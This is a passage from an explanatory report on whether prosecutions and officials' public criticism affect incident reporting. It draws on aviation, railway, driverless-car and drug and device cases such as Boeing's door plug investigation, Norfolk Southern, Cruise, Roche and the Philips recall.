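The claim that the prosecution halved reporting recurs throughout the literature and is based on these numbers. Flight International repeated it in a 2004 editorial, citing the Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL, and SKYbrary gives the same figure. The published counts fell by 42%. A count of 45 will often vary by six or seven from year to year by chance, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 19, but there may also have been fewer incidents to report. The figures begin in the year of the trial, so they don't show what was normal before it.

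LVNL (2024) says that reports fell sharply after the convictions in 2002, but nearly all of the fall came before the appeal court's verdict, and the number of reports was back to 45 two years after it. The first trial is a more likely cause, though its date is unclear. SKYbrary dates it both to August 2001 and to a year and a half after the incident, which would be mid-2000. Brüggen and Smeitink (2014) also give 2000. Brüggen was LVNL's safety manager and a prominent campaigner for just culture.

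Legal protection can't explain the recovery either, because it didn't take effect in the Netherlands until 2006 or 2007. LVNL had meanwhile begun asking controllers to report runway incursions, which may have helped. Brüggen and Smeitink say that the recovery took about five years, longer than the published counts suggest, and that controllers remained anxious about prosecution after that.

Candour may have declined more than the counts indicate. According to CANSO's guide, controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents after the case and cooperated less with investigations. This is the industry's own account, unsupported by measurements, but people who fear prosecution would plausibly first hold back the incidents that reflect worst on them.

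Other evidence suggests that prosecution doesn't always reduce reporting. Two Dutch airlines that had also faced criminal investigations after accidents, one of which led to a prosecution, told Houtman they had seen no fall in reports. One of them conceded that its campaign to encourage reporting could have hidden an effect. Houtman's interviewees seldom gave fear of judicial investigation and punishment as their first reason for not reporting, and they also mentioned shame and inconvenience. Houtman nevertheless considered it proven that judicial investigations lead to fewer reports, which is a stronger conclusion than these findings support. A Eurocontrol official told Flight International that there had so far been no comparable fall across Europe, though Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new.

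Researchers rely heavily on the Dutch case because there is little other evidence. LVNL calls it one of the only reported cases of prosecution harming incident reporting at an air traffic control provider. Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every system that moved to confidentiality, but one of the two sources they cite as examples is by Peter Nørbjerg, an investigator at the Danish air traffic service.

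### From controllers to companies

These cases concern punishment and confidentiality, and they include no data on how anyone responded to an official's public remarks. The people reporting were mostly individual pilots and controllers. A controller who fears a criminal record has a stronger and more personal reason to keep quiet than an airline that fears a harsh press release. The airline also has lawyers, customers and shareholders to consider, so the size of the Dutch or Danish effect is a poor guide to how much a company would hold back.

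The Dutch case supports one part of the argument about companies. The prosecution followed the Delta captain's complaint to the aviation police, not the controllers' own reports. If the prosecution caused the later fall in reporting, controllers reported less because colleagues had faced punishment for a mistake, even though nobody had faced punishment for reporting one. Criticizing companies equally whether they disclose or conceal incidents could discourage disclosure in the same way.

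Denmark's experience in 1997 is the closest to public criticism, because the change affected who could read the reports. The operators' complaints suggest that companies as well as pilots disliked the exposure. But the release also made it easier to identify and punish individuals, who had no immunity at the time, so the fall in reports may have had little to do with embarrassment. EUROCONTROL (2022) lists aggressive media coverage of airlines and air traffic control bodies alongside the punishment of individuals, and does not separate their effects either.

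LVNL is an example of publicity without punishment. Since 2014 it has published all its serious and major incidents on its website. LVNL's *Safety Communication* says that controllers accept the practice and that journalists pay the entries little attention. Prosecutors use the list to check that LVNL follows up on its incidents, and LVNL believes this makes them less likely to intervene. But controllers had already had legal protection for years when the list began, and LVNL chose to publish it. An airline that learned from a minister's press conference that its incidents had been made public might react very differently.

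## What happens when transport officials accuse a company of holding back?

American accident investigators have several times publicly accused a company by name of withholding information from them or of giving too much to reporters. These disputes bear more directly on corporate disclosure than the prosecution of the Dutch controllers does, because the company had to decide how to respond and the officials relied mainly on criticism. But there are only a few such cases, and without a comparison group they cannot show whether the companies would have acted differently if officials had kept quiet.

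### What companies agree to when they join an investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, along with about 500 accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't employ an expert on every aircraft and locomotive, so it relies on outside experts. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the Board invites companies with useful expertise to become "parties" to an investigation. After an accident involving a Boeing aircraft, Boeing's engineers may work beside the Board's investigators, examining the wreckage and explaining how a part should fit.

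Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which comes with several pages of rules. The company may not withhold anything relevant to the accident. It may not give the public its opinion on the cause until the Board adopts a final report, and while investigators are gathering facts, its representatives need permission to brief colleagues outside the investigation. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. In return, the company learns about a dangerous fault early enough to correct it, and its experts can check the factual reports for mistakes. It has no role in the Board's analysis, although it can submit its own proposed findings. The Board can expel a party that breaks the rules.

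The system therefore trades public disclosure for private disclosure to investigators. A manufacturer may say nothing to reporters for a year while telling investigators everything it knows, or talk freely to reporters while giving investigators too little evidence.

A federal statute also prohibits using any part of a Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal judge threw out both a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it.

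The protection has limits, though. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, quotes a rule that lets courts admit the factual reports that individual investigators write. Parties also promise not to claim legal privilege over information they received through the investigation. If bolts were missing from an aircraft, a claimant's lawyer can use the investigators' factual report to prove it, but can't use the Board's conclusion about why they were missing. The law covers only suits for damages, so it doesn't protect a company from prosecutors.

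Companies sometimes find the limits on what they can say convenient. At a hearing in March 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that some companies had cited the Board's confidentiality rules to limit what they gave Congress, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Investigations Report* (2025). In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Oversight Committee Democrats Reveal New Information* (2023), members accused the railway Norfolk Southern of using a Board investigation as a "shield" in this way.

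### Boeing and the names of the door team

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 about ten minutes after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. In a preliminary report on 6 February, the Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and somebody had closed it without the bolts. The Board wanted to know who had closed it and to see the paperwork.

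Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told the Senate Commerce Committee on 6 March that after two months the Board still didn't have the names of the 25 people on the team that handled the doors. *NTSB says Boeing is withholding key details about door plug* (Rose, 2024) reports that she called this "absurd". Boeing had told investigators that it couldn't find any record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. But Homendy told senators that she knew of nothing missing from Spirit AeroSystems, a Boeing supplier whose contractors had worked on the aircraft, and she thanked the FAA for its help.

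The senators were angrier than Homendy. Maria Cantwell, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Boeing after the hearing and gave it 48 hours to hand over the names and documents or explain why it couldn't, according to the committee's *Cantwell to Boeing*.

Boeing disputed Homendy's account the same day. Its spokesman, Connor Greenwood, told Rose that the company had named some employees, including door specialists, early in the investigation because it believed they would have relevant information. He said Boeing had "now provided the full list" in response to a recent request. He also said that if nobody had documented the work, Boeing had no records of it to share.

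The dates Homendy later gave the committee, which CNN reported, partly support both sides. The Board first asked for the names of relevant employees on 9 January, and Boeing took until 2 February to supply some. But the Board, which was preparing for interviews at the factory, didn't ask for another list until 2 March, four days before the hearing.

Homendy gave these dates in a letter of 13 March. By then, investigators had interviewed employees but still didn't know who had closed the plug. A week earlier, she had helped draw attention to the names of front-line workers. In the letter, she wrote that she had become "increasingly concerned" that the focus on those names would discourage workers from giving information. She had told her staff to use the Board's legal authority to protect the identities of those who came forward, and she stressed that the Board was not looking for anyone to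 punish.

The next dispute was about Boeing saying too much. On 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, head of quality at Boeing's commercial aircraft division, gave reporters a long-planned briefing on factory improvements and talked about the door plug. Two days later the Board announced sanctions in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (NTSB, 2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the evidence the Board was collecting, and could not question other participants at a hearing in August. The Board also said it would compel Boeing to appear at the hearing, and it reported the briefing to the Justice Department, which was already investigating the company.

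Timothy LeBaron, the director of the Board's aviation safety office, made the complaint in a letter to Boeing's chief executive (NTSB, 2024). Lund had speculated about the cause, and some of what she told reporters was either inaccurate or new to the investigators. The week before, another Boeing executive had said that a separate incident, on a Southwest Airlines flight, had nothing to do with the aircraft's design or manufacture, although the Board hadn't ruled out either. LeBaron also objected that Boeing had described the door plug investigation as a search for the person who did the work. The March hearing must have given many people the same impression, since Homendy and the senators spent much of it discussing who that person was.

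### What the pressure on Boeing achieved

The hearing may have helped the Board get the full list. On the day Homendy complained, after two months of requests for information, Boeing announced that it had handed the list over. But Boeing may have been about to answer the request of 2 March anyway. Pressure could not produce the paperwork, because Boeing's employees had apparently never filled it in.

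The list also turned out to be less useful than the argument over it suggested. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, which announced its findings in June 2025, reported that Boeing's procedures reserved this job for specialised workers and that none of them was working when somebody closed the plug. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever removed such a plug, and that person was on holiday, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. The list may therefore not have included whoever left out the bolts. Investigators never found out who it was, Michigan Public (2025) reported. They were still able to attribute the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately.

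The harm from the publicity is harder to judge. If a mechanic kept quiet for fear of becoming the person everyone blamed, the investigators would probably never know. Homendy was well placed to see the danger, but her letter warned of it without showing how many people stayed silent. She had also told the senators that a Justice Department investigation might make employees feel unsafe speaking to the Board, and the threat of prosecution probably frightens people more than a Senate hearing does. Some workers did talk, and they described pressure to work quickly and to do jobs they weren't qualified for, which is the kind of evidence the Board needed to reach its conclusion.

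Public pressure was always more likely to get Boeing to produce the list of names than to get workers to testify. Executives feel that pressure and can have a list compiled in an afternoon. Testimony had to come from factory workers, who had little to gain from Boeing's reputation for cooperation and might lose their jobs by admitting a mistake. An official who wants both the list and the testimony could ask for the names privately and criticize the company publicly only if it refuses.

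### Tesla and Norfolk Southern

The Board's dispute with Tesla in 2018 was entirely about what the company told the public. On 23 March, a Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, crashed in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation. A week after the crash, it announced that Autopilot had been on, that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive, and that the car hadn't detected his hands on the wheel for the six seconds before impact.

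Robert Sumwalt, then the Board's chairman, telephoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on 6 April to explain the rules. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation, according to a letter from Sumwalt (NTSB, 2018). A few days later, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang for the crash. The Board told Musk on 11 April that it had removed Tesla. Tesla insisted that it had already withdrawn, according to the timeline in *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018).

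Tesla presented its departure as a defence of openness. Fortune (2018) reported that the company called an agreement barring it from releasing information for over a year "unacceptable" and complained that the Board was itself releasing incomplete information. The complaint has some force, because the rules let investigators release facts that embarrass a company but forbid the company to reply. But Tesla had mostly released facts that pointed to the driver's responsibility, while the family was considering a lawsuit. Such disclosures give the public more information, but not necessarily a more candid account.

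A company that is no longer a party to an investigation can say what it likes about its own product, and Tesla published a long defence of Autopilot the day after the penalty. Some cooperation continued, since Sumwalt's letter left Tesla a party to two other investigations, one of a crash and one of a battery fire. When the Board punished Boeing six years later, it considered expulsion but kept Boeing as a party without access to the evidence. Boeing therefore lost most of the benefits of the party agreement but still had to obey its limits on public statements.

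With Norfolk Southern, the Board saved its harshest criticism for the end. On 3 February 2023 one of the railway's trains, carrying hazardous materials, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Crews later vented and burned vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical, from five tank cars, a decision that the Board came to regard as flawed. At the close of the Board's final meeting on the accident, on 25 June 2024, Homendy called the railway's abuse of the party process "unprecedented and reprehensible". Stephens (2024), in *NTSB chair rips Norfolk Southern’s ‘unprecedented and reprehensible’ response to derailment probe*, reported her complaints in detail:

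- The railway repeatedly delayed or failed to provide information, and Homendy twice threatened to issue subpoenas.
- The lead investigator asked five times for the locomotive's full recordings, then learned that all but 20 minutes had gone because the railway had put the locomotive back into service.
- One of the railway's contractors denied having written records of temperatures in the tank cars, but text messages and emails later showed that it did.
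- The railway ran its own experiments on vinyl chloride and appealed directly to Board members when the lead investigator refused to accept the results.

Homendy also described a recent meeting that ended in what she took to be a threat. Norfolk Southern replied that it had cooperated "fully and ethically" at all times.

A year earlier, Homendy had been much more polite. In her closing remarks at a June 2023 hearing, which the NTSB published, she thanked the parties for cooperating "throughout the investigation". The Board already knew about the lost recordings, because the railway had reported the loss that February. Perhaps the railway's worst behaviour came later, or perhaps Homendy didn't want to antagonise a company whose help she still needed.

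By June 2024 Homendy no longer needed that help, so her criticism could neither harm nor improve the investigation. Its main value would be as a warning to other companies, though it came too late to influence Boeing, since Lund gave her briefing on the same day. Allan Rutter, a former head of the federal railway regulator, doubted that the meeting was the right place for the criticism, and Homendy herself had worried that it would overshadow the safety findings. She also promised to review whether the Board's policies protected it adequately from interference, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Changing those policies might influence the next company's behavior more than a rebuke would.

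### Cruise and the part of the crash it left out

Unlike the Board, California's Department of Motor Vehicles can stop a driverless car company from operating in the state, and in October 2023 it did this to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October, a driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

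Cruise told the public about the other driver and its own car's braking, but not about the dragging. The department accused Cruise of showing its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and said it had learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, that a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging to the officials.

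The department's public criticism was mostly about what Cruise had left out rather than the crash itself, so it should have encouraged other companies to disclose more. The case also shows how easily a partial account can fail, since several agencies had an interest in the crash and Cruise couldn't control whether they shared information with each other.

It is uncertain how much the omission itself hurt Cruise. When the department suspended its permits on 24 October, it cited the danger of the cars as well as the misleading account, and it might have suspended them over the dragging alone. The criminal penalty was specifically for false reporting. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. That is a small sum for a company of its size, and losing its permits surely hurt far more.

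General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, so nobody can now observe whether Cruise would have become more candid. A better test would be whether its competitors described their crashes more fully after October 2023. Counting their reports wouldn't answer that, because Cruise did report its crash but left out the worst part.

### The freight railways' promise

Officials also use public pressure to bring companies into voluntary reporting schemes. The clearest recent example is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways, which began as a trial in 2007. Workers report near misses in confidence to NASA, as pilots do. A team that usually includes managers, union representatives and the regulator's staff then looks for remedies.

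A railway that joins agrees not to discipline workers for what they report, with some exceptions. The exceptions include events that injured someone, released hazardous material or involved a deliberate violation, under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a rule that protects the licences of train crews who report. NASA also protects the railway's confidentiality.

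Accidents and incidents per million train miles have since fallen by about 20% at railways in the scheme and by 3% at other railways. CBS News published these figures from the regulator in an August 2025 investigation, *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. Railways that volunteer may already have taken safety more seriously, so the scheme may not explain the whole difference.

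After the East Palestine derailment, Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, publicly called on the large freight railways to join the federal close call reporting scheme. FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting* reported that all seven had promised to do so by March 2023. Their trade association also asked for changes to the scheme. It complained that NASA's staff, who collect the reports, didn't know enough about railways to get the right details and took at least 30 days to pass on a report. It also wanted railways to be able to act against workers who repeatedly used the scheme to avoid discipline. According to Fortune (2024), the association argued that the aviation scheme allows airlines to discipline a worker who reports the same violation more than once in five years.

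Norfolk Southern was the first to act. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in January 2024 that about 1,000 of the railroad's workers in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke would take part in a one-year trial. BNSF followed in April with a one-year trial for about 650 dispatchers, according to *BNSF Railway, ATDA and FRA Reach C3RS Safety Agreement*. The table also draws on the Federal Railroad Administration's list of members, *Participating Railroads*, dated 19 March 2026.

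| Large freight railway | Who could report | On the regulator's list in March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk Southern | About 1,000 train and yard workers at three sites, and later some dispatchers | Yes, as a trial |
| BNSF | About 650 dispatchers | No |
| Union Pacific, CSX, Canadian National, Canadian Pacific Kansas City | Nobody | No |

Jim Mathews, who leads a passengers' association and took part in the negotiations, says the large railways employ 120,000 workers. The two trials initially covered about 1,650 of them, or 1.4%. The number of participating railways didn't grow. Congress's auditors, the GAO, counted 23 in a report from before the promise, and the 2026 list has 22, most of them passenger lines and small freight railways. The two counts may not use exactly the same method, but there is no sign of a large increase.

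The main obstacle was discipline. The regulator set up a working group of railways and unions to settle the terms, but disbanded it in March 2025 after deciding that more meetings would probably achieve nothing. The railways called the scheme cumbersome and no better than their own hotlines. Unions replied that workers were reluctant to use these hotlines because they feared retribution. One union official in the group recalled railway representatives dismissing the scheme as a "get-out-of-jail-free" program.

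Buttigieg's campaign therefore produced a promise within weeks but very little participation in three years. The promise required almost nothing of the railways and helped them while the public was angry. Keeping it would have meant giving up some of their power to punish employees, and by the time they had to decide, Buttigieg had left office and East Palestine had long been out of the headlines. Still, the pressure probably had some effect. Without it, Norfolk Southern might not have run even a small trial, and BNSF probably would not have run one a year after another company's derailment.

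The regulator has since tried to make joining easier. Under its April 2026 rule, participating railways no longer need to apply for waivers from regulations that would otherwise make them revoke the licences of some workers who report mistakes. But participation remains voluntary, and officials justified the rule partly by noting that it would reduce paperwork even if no more railways joined. A safety director at the SMART-TD union was still urging the large railways to take part two months before the rule, in *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system* (Cassity, 2026).

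Even when a railway joins, its workers have to trust the scheme enough to use it. Amtrak belonged to the scheme in 2016, but its unions had temporarily pulled out amid a contract dispute, after the company introduced a zero-tolerance safety policy. That April, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. The Board's investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, many involving workers breaking safety rules, and concluded that a close call program could have prevented the accident.

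Trust was also a problem in the trial that followed the railways' promise. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) doesn't name the railway it studied, but the details match Norfolk Southern's trial. Workers doubted that the scheme would keep their reports confidential or protect them from discipline. The number of reports varied between the three sites, and many lacked the detail the review teams needed to analyse them easily.

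Team members thought the trial's length was partly to blame. The railway had abandoned earlier safety initiatives after a year and had originally planned to run this one for 12 months, so workers had some reason to expect it to end too. The regulator's first demonstration of the scheme had lasted five years. The evaluators collected their evidence during the first nine months, but the railway later extended the trial to about 18 months, which gave workers more time to see whether colleagues who reported mistakes got into trouble.

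## Do drug and device warnings change how many adverse events are reported?

The law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to pass on reports of harm, whereas the freight railways could promise to join a reporting scheme and then mostly stay out of it. Researchers have also measured what happens to drug and device reports after officials speak, which hardly anyone has done in transport. But the officials were nearly always warning about a product rather than criticising its maker.

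### How a report reaches the regulator

Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect of a new drug, so regulators keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. This work, called pharmacovigilance, relies heavily on adverse event reports, which record that somebody used a product and then suffered harm, whether or not the product caused it.

In the United States, patients and doctors may report adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, but they don't have to. If they tell the manufacturer instead, it must forward the report to the FDA, according to *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics*. Drug makers have 15 days to report an event that is serious and new. Device makers normally have 30 days, or five working days for certain high-risk events, according to RAPS,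 a professional body for people who work in regulation.

The FDA's drug database is large but very incomplete. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) analysed more than 32 million reports from it. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) cites estimates from the early 2000s that between 1% and 10% of adverse events reached the FDA, though reporting has grown since.

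A drug maker is less able than an airline to conceal an incident, because patients know they are ill and can go to the regulator themselves, while an airline may be the only organisation that knows about a near miss. But the drug maker still has to decide whether a complaint to a call centre counts as a report, how serious the event was and whether the label already covers it. It can make these decisions wrongly or late without intending to hide anything.

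A warning on a drug's label can lawfully slow the reporting of side effects. Once the label warns adequately about a side effect, the manufacturer can include new cases in a quarterly report instead of sending each one within 15 days. An analyst who saw fewer reports in the weeks after a warning might wrongly conclude that the company had become more secretive.

### What happened after drug warnings

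Evidence from France suggests that warnings can stimulate reporting. Before a safety alert linked pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, to heart valve damage, the national database contained no reports of the problem. It received 63 after the alert. Five of these described damage that had occurred before the alert, which someone had either not reported or not connected to the drug. The other 58 are harder to interpret because the alert may have led doctors to examine the hearts of patients who felt well, which would raise the share of cases detected as well as the share reported.

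Publicity about one product can also increase reports about competing products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market because it could cause severe muscle breakdown, French reports of the same problem with other drugs of its type rose from 25 to 63.

These were well-known scares, however, and a typical warning may have much less effect. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared the number of reports in the two quarters before and the two quarters after FDA alerts for 100 drugs. For the 43 drugs where it was possible, the study repeated the comparison using a false alert date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the false ones, and by at least 50% after seven of each.

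The false dates are a useful check because reports about a new drug often grow as more people take it. But when Hoffman and colleagues compared whole years, the year after the false alert was also the year before the real one. Reports of the side effect named in the alert rose by a median of 59% after the false dates and fell by 5% after the real ones. The FDA likely issued its alert partly because reports were already increasing. If so, the false dates exaggerate how much reporting would have grown without an alert, and the comparison could hide a real effect. Most of the authors worked for a private company, AdverseEvents, Inc., and used a data platform built for this database.

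A later analysis of 16 FDA warnings from 2010 to 2015 excluded any side effect that British, Canadian or Australian regulators had already warned about, since American doctors might have heard about it from abroad. Two of the 16 warnings had data too poor to use. Reports of the named side effect rose significantly after seven of the other 14. The rise was large for four of those seven, with the odds that a report mentioned the side effect increasing between 3.9 and 40.6 times. So warnings sometimes increase reports of a side effect, but not reliably.

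Advertising by lawyers could be an alternative explanation for the large rises. American law firms advertise heavily on television for patients whom a drug may have injured, and drug makers argue in court that the advertisements inflate the number of reports. Tippett and Chen tested this with 412,901 reports about 28 groups of drugs that had featured in such advertisements. Over one year, they found no significant relationship between the volume of advertising and the volume of reports. A drug did tend to have more reports when the FDA had acted on its safety, when the media covered it and when more people searched for it on Google. These are only correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a surge of reports can cause the FDA to act and journalists to write.

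A change in the law can also increase the number of reports, even if no one has become more willing to report. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a study of attention deficit drugs in Germany, found that reports increased between 2017 and 2018. It attributes the increase mainly to new European rules that required companies to forward non-serious cases. It also suggests that published warnings may have caused a peak in reports for two of the drugs in 2013.

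Backlogs have a similar effect. The 16-warning analysis had to leave out two warnings, one of which concerned varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. In a single quarter before the varenicline warning, the FDA received 26,000 reports of older events that had not reached its database properly. Counting reports by the date they arrived would have made it look as if adverse events had suddenly surged.

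### How extra reports distort a comparison

Regulators rarely know exactly how many people have taken a drug, so they can't easily calculate how often it causes harm. Instead, they compare reports about that drug with reports about others. If panic attacks make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, that drug deserves a closer look.

The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio. For each of two drugs, analysts divide the number of reports that mention the event by the number that don't, then divide the first drug's result by the second's. A ratio of 1 means the event appears in the same share of reports for both drugs.

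Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about each of three drugs, and then warns the public that drug A might cause panic attacks. Thirty patients who would not otherwise have reported a panic attack now do so, and nothing else changes.

| | Panic attacks before | Other events before | Panic attacks after | Other events after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10 | 990 | 40 | 990 |
| Drug B | 10 | 990 | 10 | 990 |
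| Drug C | 20 | 980 | 20 | 980 |

Before the warning, the ratio for drug A compared with drug B was 1. Afterwards it was (40/990) ÷ (10/990) = 4, although drug A was no more dangerous than before.

The extra reports also make drug C look safer. Its ratio, compared with A and B together, was about 2 before the warning, high enough to interest an analyst. Afterwards it is about 0.8, which hides a possible problem with drug C. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010), in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, used French data to investigate the danger that reports about known side effects make new ones harder to detect.

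The ratio can also fall while reports rise. After a French alert about tuberculosis in patients taking infliximab, an arthritis drug, reports rose from two to seven but the ratio fell from 1,500 to 430. With so few cases, both ratios are extremely uncertain.

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is a recent example. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees medicines in the EU, began reviewing the drug after an alert from Iceland's regulator, amid concern about psychiatric effects. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) compared adverse event reports to the FDA from 2018–2022 with those from 2023–2024. The share mentioning panic attacks rose from 6.7 to 42.0 per 10,000 reports for semaglutide, but fell slightly, from 14.3 to 12.9, for all other drugs together.

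Publicity is a plausible cause, but the people taking semaglutide were also changing, as more of them used it to lose weight. After Melamed and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the reason for treatment, the ratio compared with all other drugs was 0.76 before July 2023 and 2.15 from that month on. The adjustment was incomplete, partly because half of the semaglutide reports didn't give the patient's age. In an earlier pooled analysis of four clinical trials, 3 of 2,116 people taking semaglutide had panic attacks, as did 2 of 1,261 taking a placebo. These results provide some reassurance about the drug itself, but the numbers are too small to rule out a rare effect.

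The same uncertainty affects comparisons between rival companies' products. Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, examined European reports about people using the drugs to manage their weight. Suicide or self-injury appeared in 141 of 9,423 reports for semaglutide and 47 of 8,360 for tirzepatide, a newer competitor, a ratio of 2.69. European and American regulators have found no evidence that drugs of this kind cause suicidal behaviour. The ratio can't show whether the gap comes from the drug, differences between the patients, or the attention semaglutide had received.

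A manufacturer therefore has a reason to fear even mild, justified warnings about its product. A warning may prompt reports that make the product look worse than a competitor's, and lawyers can use those reports in court. Tippett and Chen describe a hip implant maker that wanted to blame lawyers' advertising for a jump in complaints after a recall. But a company that fears these reports has little opportunity to report less, since most of the extra reports start with patients and doctors and the company must forward those it receives.

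### Roche's unassessed reports

Officials seldom criticise a drug company publicly for how it handles reports, but the European Medicines Agency did so in June 2012, when it announced deficiencies at the Swiss drug maker Roche. About 80,000 reports had come in through a programme that helped American patients with insurance and payment, and nobody had assessed whether Roche needed to send them to European authorities. The reports included 15,161 deaths, but the programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, partly to manage insurance payments and shipments.

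Britain's medicines regulator found the problem during a routine inspection. A spokesman for the European agency said that such a high-profile rebuke was unusual and reflected a wish to check for systemic problems, according to Fox News. Roche said its failure to report the cases was unintentional.

The agency told Roche to submit immediately every event it already knew to be reportable, and to provide a plan by 27 June for assessing the rest. Roche would have had to comply even if the agency had said nothing in public. The law already required the reports and inspectors knew they existed, so Roche could gain nothing by withholding them any longer. The inspection and the order probably account for most of what Roche reported afterwards.

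The backlog also was less serious than it first appeared. In 2013 a Roche spokesman said that the figure of 80,000 had come down to about 23,000, Fox News reported. The original announcement had given 23,000 as the number of reports in a separate, badly handled group, so somebody may have confused the two. In November 2013 the European Medicines Agency finished reviewing the additional data and found no important new safety concerns.

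The formal case took much longer, from October 2012 to December 2017. It covered 19 medicines and was the first under a European regulation that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's EU turnover, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). Unlike the announcement, the investigation was confidential. The European Commission closed the case without a fine because Roche had corrected the problems. The European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* quotes a Roche statement accepting all the inspectors' findings.

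The agency publicly criticised Roche within weeks of the inspection report, but the decision about a penalty took another five and a half years. The announcement may have been more useful to other drug makers than the penalty decision. The agency criticised Roche for leaving reports unread, not for anything the company had volunteered, and its announcement identified a place where other companies might find the same problem. If they then searched their own patient programmes, reports from those programmes should have risen across the industry after June 2012. The agency's announcements about Roche don't include figures that would show whether they did.

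### The Philips recall

Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to crumbling sound-dampening foam in its ventilators and sleep apnoea machines. None of the reports mentioned an injury or a death. Philips began a recall in June 2021, and by the end of September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports.

The figures below come from FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024), except the monthly averages, which are calculated from those figures.

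| Period | Reports | Average per month | Reports of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 – April 2022 | over 21,000 | 1,600 | 130 |
| May – July 2022 | over 48,000 | 16,000 | 57 |
| August – October 2022 | over 21,000 | 7,000 | 106 |
| November – December 2022 | over 8,000 | 4,000 | 81 |
| January – March 2023 | over 6,000 | 2,000 | 44 |
| April – June 2023 | over 4,000 | 1,300 | 32 |
| July – September 2023 | over 7,000 | 2,300 | 111 |

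Reports rose because people learned about the problem, since the foam can't have started failing thousands of times more often in the month that Philips raised its concerns. A user who had been coughing for two years now had a reason to suspect the machine, and could report it to Philips or directly to the FDA. The published totals combine Philips's mandatory reports with voluntary ones from patients and doctors, so they don't show how much of the rise came from the company.

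The legal duty to report probably contributed too. A device maker must file a report when it learns of an event that reasonably suggests its product may have caused serious harm. A complaint about headaches might not have met that test before Philips knew that the foam could be dangerous, but might have met it afterwards. The FDA also revised its death counts after Philips reviewed earlier reports, so the figures changed because of later review as well as new events.

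Official pressure may help explain the peak. On 10 March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify all users, suppliers and health care providers about the recall and the risks from the foam. Reports were most frequent from May to July, roughly when one would expect people to respond to such notices. But Philips may also have been clearing a backlog in those months. About 1 in 840 reports at the peak described a death, compared with about 1 in 160 in the first period. Most of the additional reports therefore described something less severe, which fits both explanations.

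In a bulletin, the FDA also asked Philips to update customers monthly about replacements. It later reached a consent decree with the company, a settlement that a court can enforce. By then Philips had faced a recall, an order, an inspection and public attention. The case shows how far reports can rise once users learn of a danger, but it is poor evidence about the effect of criticism, because Philips announced the recall before the FDA's public order and the later pressures overlapped.

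### Late reports about medical devices

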